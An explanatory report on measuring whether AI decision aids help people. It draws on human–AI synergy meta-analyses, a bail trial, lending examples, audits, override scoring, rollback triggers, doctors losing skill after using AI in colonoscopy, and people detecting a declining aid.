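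The 2024 analysis covered 370 such results, called effect sizes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated it in October 2026 using AI agents that search for new experiments and extract the figures. The update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

| Comparison | *g* in 2024 | *g* in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
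| People with AI against the better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Like the 2024 analysis, the update found that AI helped people, but that on average the pair did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 2026 synergy figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The other 88% could not show whether the AI would have done better without the person.

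In both analyses, AI improved people's performance most when it was better at the task than they were. In the 2024 analysis, pairs of people and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions (a synergy of 0.19 against −0.27), although the 0.19 could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

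Explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with negative synergy when they didn't. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, so they may understate what people can achieve with practice.

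Vaccaro and colleagues treat the patterns in the update as ideas to test. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some with disappointing results were never published. Removing outliers changes the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments probably used models that newer ones have surpassed.

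A bank has to measure how well its clerks alone, its model alone and the two together do on its own cases, because even a perfectly measured average would not show which works best there. The researchers estimate that more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, such as whether the task involved hotel reviews or birds. The average is still a reason not to assume that the clerks and the model will do best together.

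### A randomised trial of bail decisions

Courts and hospitals are often unwilling to let an untested model make real decisions, but researchers can still measure how well it would decide alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) does this with a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed bond or to demand cash as a condition of release. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

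The researchers showed the judge the formula's recommendation in a random half of cases, and the judge always made the decision. They could calculate the recommendation for the other half too. In the 1,891 first arrests they analysed, the formula recommended cash bail 36% of the time. The judge demanded cash bail in 25% of cases without the recommendation and 26% of cases with it.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it in 76% of cases instead of 70%, but did not measurably improve the decisions. The formula alone would have demanded cash from more people who would have caused no trouble if released. Llama 3, an older language model that received the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was preferable to the formula if an unnecessary demand for cash was at least about as bad as a release that went wrong. If unnecessary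 demands mattered much less, the data could not show which was better.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, in one county. Judges might also learn from the recommendations and apply what they learned in cases where the recommendations were hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike.

Randomising was worthwhile because simpler studies of the same formula had contradicted one another. Ben-Michael and colleagues' supporting information lists several that compared courts before and after reforms that included the formula. Two found that judges released more people on a signed promise, by 11 percentage points in one study and 20 in the other, with no change in missed court dates. Another found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, and a fourth found that they eventually rose. Other parts of the reforms, or changes in who the police arrested, could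 have caused any of these results.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bail trial also had to deal with the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a signed promise.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans, which D’Amour was advising. If a loan officer approved someone the AI would have refused, the company could see whether the borrower repaid, but if the officer refused someone the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

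A randomised trial partly solves the problem. For example, a lender could randomly assign each of 2,000 applicants either to an officer who decides alone or to one who sees a model's advice.

| Result per 1,000 applicants | Officers alone | Officers with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 660 |
| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 60 |
| Refused | 300 | 280 |

The lender can compare the two groups' errors even though nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Because it assigned applicants at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers who saw the model approved 30 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused about 30 fewer. They also made 10 fewer bad loans. Apart from chance differences between the groups, seeing the model therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 applicants.

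The trial can only give a range for how well the model would perform alone. Suppose the model would have approved 740 of the 1,000 applicants whom officers judged alone. The officers approved 650 of these, and 600 repaid. They refused the other 90, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The model would have made 80 fewer errors than the officers if all 90 had repaid, and 100 more if all 90 had defaulted. It would have made fewer errors than the officers if fewer than 40 of the 90 had defaulted.

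A lender could settle the question by approving a random sample of such applicants for small loans. It also needs to decide how bad each kind of error is, since the example counts them equally. D’Amour points out that a default mostly harms the lender, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. A lender that looks only at its own accounts will therefore miss some of the harm.

### Running the model silently first

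Before a model affects anyone, an organisation can run it silently. The model scores every new case, while people decide as before without seeing the scores. A bank that did this for a few weeks would find out whether the scores arrive in time, which fields are missing from live data, and how many transfers would fall in its review band. It would also collect decisions that the model had not influenced, which it needs to test whether its clerks have information that the model lacks.

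Silent running lets the bank compare people alone with the model alone, though the selective labels problem still applies. It can't show how clerks will respond to the model's scores, or whether thieves will change their methods once the bank acts on those scores. The bank can add a third arm, clerks using the model's scores, by showing them the scores for a random half of the transfers they review.

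Such a trial may need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 92%, the bank would need about 3,200 transfers in each half, compared with about 700 in each half for an improvement from 85% to 90%. A bank that can't run a trial large enough to detect a small improvement should at least check that the arrangement does no serious harm.

### Auditing the automated cases

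After launch, nobody reviews the automated cases unless the organisation arranges it. The organisation should regularly draw a random sample of these cases and have someone investigate each one fully, without seeing the model's decision.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*. A single error in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

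Whether 1% is low enough depends on the decision. The bank in the earlier example should release transfers only when the chance of fraud is below 0.68%. To be 95% confident that the fraud rate among released transfers is below that, it would need to audit about 440 of them and find no fraud. Even then, the error rate in one group could be well above the average. If 5% of the transfers go abroad, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 would show only that the error rate for foreign transfers is below about 18%. The bank should therefore draw a separate sample from any small group that matters.

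Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean cases put the upper limit on the error rate at 2% instead of 1%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting known errors among the cases that people review and counting how many they catch. This works for both auditors and reviewers, and it exposes a reviewer who approves everything.

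### Scoring the overrides

Each time a reviewer departs from the model's recommendation, the organisation should record the recommendation, the model version, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. It should add the outcome once that is known.

Suppose clerks released 200 transfers last month that the model alone would have blocked, and 12 turned out to be fraudulent. Suppose also that each fraud costs the bank £980 and each wrongly blocked customer costs it £20 in lost goodwill. The clerks were right 94% of the time, but the 12 frauds cost £11,760, while blocking all 200 transfers would have cost £3,760, so the overrides left the bank £8,000 worse off.

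The bank might still want to keep some of them. If 80 of the releases followed a phone call to the customer and none of those was fraudulent, the calls were probably useful, and the clerks' other reasons for releasing transfers probably weren't. The bank could then let clerks release such transfers only after a call.

Overrides in the other direction are harder to score because of the selective labels problem, but the bank can investigate a random sample of the transfers its clerks blocked. In the bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues checked whether seeing the formula's recommendation helped the judge overrule it correctly, and found no clear improvement.

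### Agreeing when to return cases to people

An organisation should decide before launch which results would lead it to return cases to people, and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise, managers who have spent money on a system may explain away each bad result. A bank might use the following triggers, with made-up figures for illustration.

| What the bank measures | Trigger | What the bank does |
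|---|---|---|
| errors in a weekly audit of 300 automated transfers | 5 or more | sends the affected kinds of transfer to clerks |
| fraud among transfers with scores of about 2% | more than 4% | recalibrates the model and resets the review band |
| planted frauds that clerks miss | more than 20% | narrows the review band and looks for the cause |
| transfers in the review band | 50% more than last month | checks for shift before adding staff |

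The first trigger is set at five errors in a weekly sample of 300 so that chance alone rarely sets it off. If the normal error rate is 0.5%, a sample will contain 1.5 errors on average, and five or more in about one week a year. If the rate rises to 2%, the trigger has a 71% chance of going off in any given week. A trigger of three errors would catch the rise sooner but would also go off by chance in about ten weeks a year.

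Organisations can seldom return every automated case to people, because most will have reassigned the staff who used to decide them. The bank might return only foreign transfers, go back to an older version of the model or apply a simple rule while an analyst looks for the fault. It should also agree on the conditions for automating more. A better model can narrow the range of cases worth reviewing, as the recalculation for the fact-checkers showed.

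### When the model or the people change

The model may change even if the incoming cases stay the same. A supplier can update a language model without changing its name, or an organisation can retrain its own model on records that its earlier decisions shaped. The bank can catch many such changes by testing each new version on a fixed set of past cases before it goes live.

People also change, and a machine's help may weaken the skills they need when it is absent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the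 date.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Margondai and colleagues summarise other published objections, including that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

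Critics also noted that the fall in the average number of adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against the finding than it sounds, because the average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

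If the decline was real, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may have paid less attention instead. Scientific American quotes the researchers as suggesting that regular use of such tools can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without them. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, called for more studies and said there was no established remedy.

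Margondai and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, a method airlines already use to maintain pilots' skills. But the Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so practice alone may not be enough. Margondai and colleagues also cite evidence that older technologies did not always weaken skills, such as reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

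An organisation can measure the effect on its own staff by continuing the first arm of its trial, so that reviewers always decide a small random share of cases without the model. A lasting fall in their accuracy on those cases is a warning that they may be losing skill. How much this matters depends on whether they will ever have to work without the model. For example, a bank that plans to send all transfers to clerks when its model fails needs clerks who can still judge them unaided.

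### Whether people notice a silent decline

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment that tested whether people notice when a decision aid gets worse. Sixty people used an aid to inspect pictures of phone screens for scratches, and learned during training that it was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 cases, its accuracy stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. Participants checked each answer and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

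Tan and colleagues estimated how far accuracy had to fall before half of the participants would report it.

| Cases seen | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 cases are extrapolations, because no aid in the experiment fell by more than 10 points. By 100 cases, people needed a larger fall to become suspicious of the aid that had started out better. Tan and colleagues suggest that its good record led people to dismiss early errors as chance.

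People raised more false alarms about the 75% aid, so its lower threshold doesn't mean that they judged it more accurately. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid within 100 cases when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. When accuracy fell by 5 points, the chances were 68% for the 75% aid and 55% for the 90% aid. Reports of a decline in the 90% aid were therefore rarer but more informative.

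The small number of cases probably caused much of the difficulty. Suppose an analyst counts the errors of an aid that used to be right 90% of the time, and raises an alarm at 15 or more in 100 cases. If errors occur at random, the analyst will catch a fall to 85% about 54% of the time and raise a false alarm about 7% of the time when accuracy has not changed, which is hardly better than the participants did. To catch the same fall 90% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time, the analyst would need about 360 cases.

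Unlike most reviewers, the participants also knew that a decline was possible and checked every answer. A clerk who sees a few errors a week is unlikely to notice a change of five points. Ten clerks who each handle 200 transfers a day handle 2,000 between them. The bank can detect the change much sooner by combining their records, provided it checks enough cases to know which decisions were wrong.
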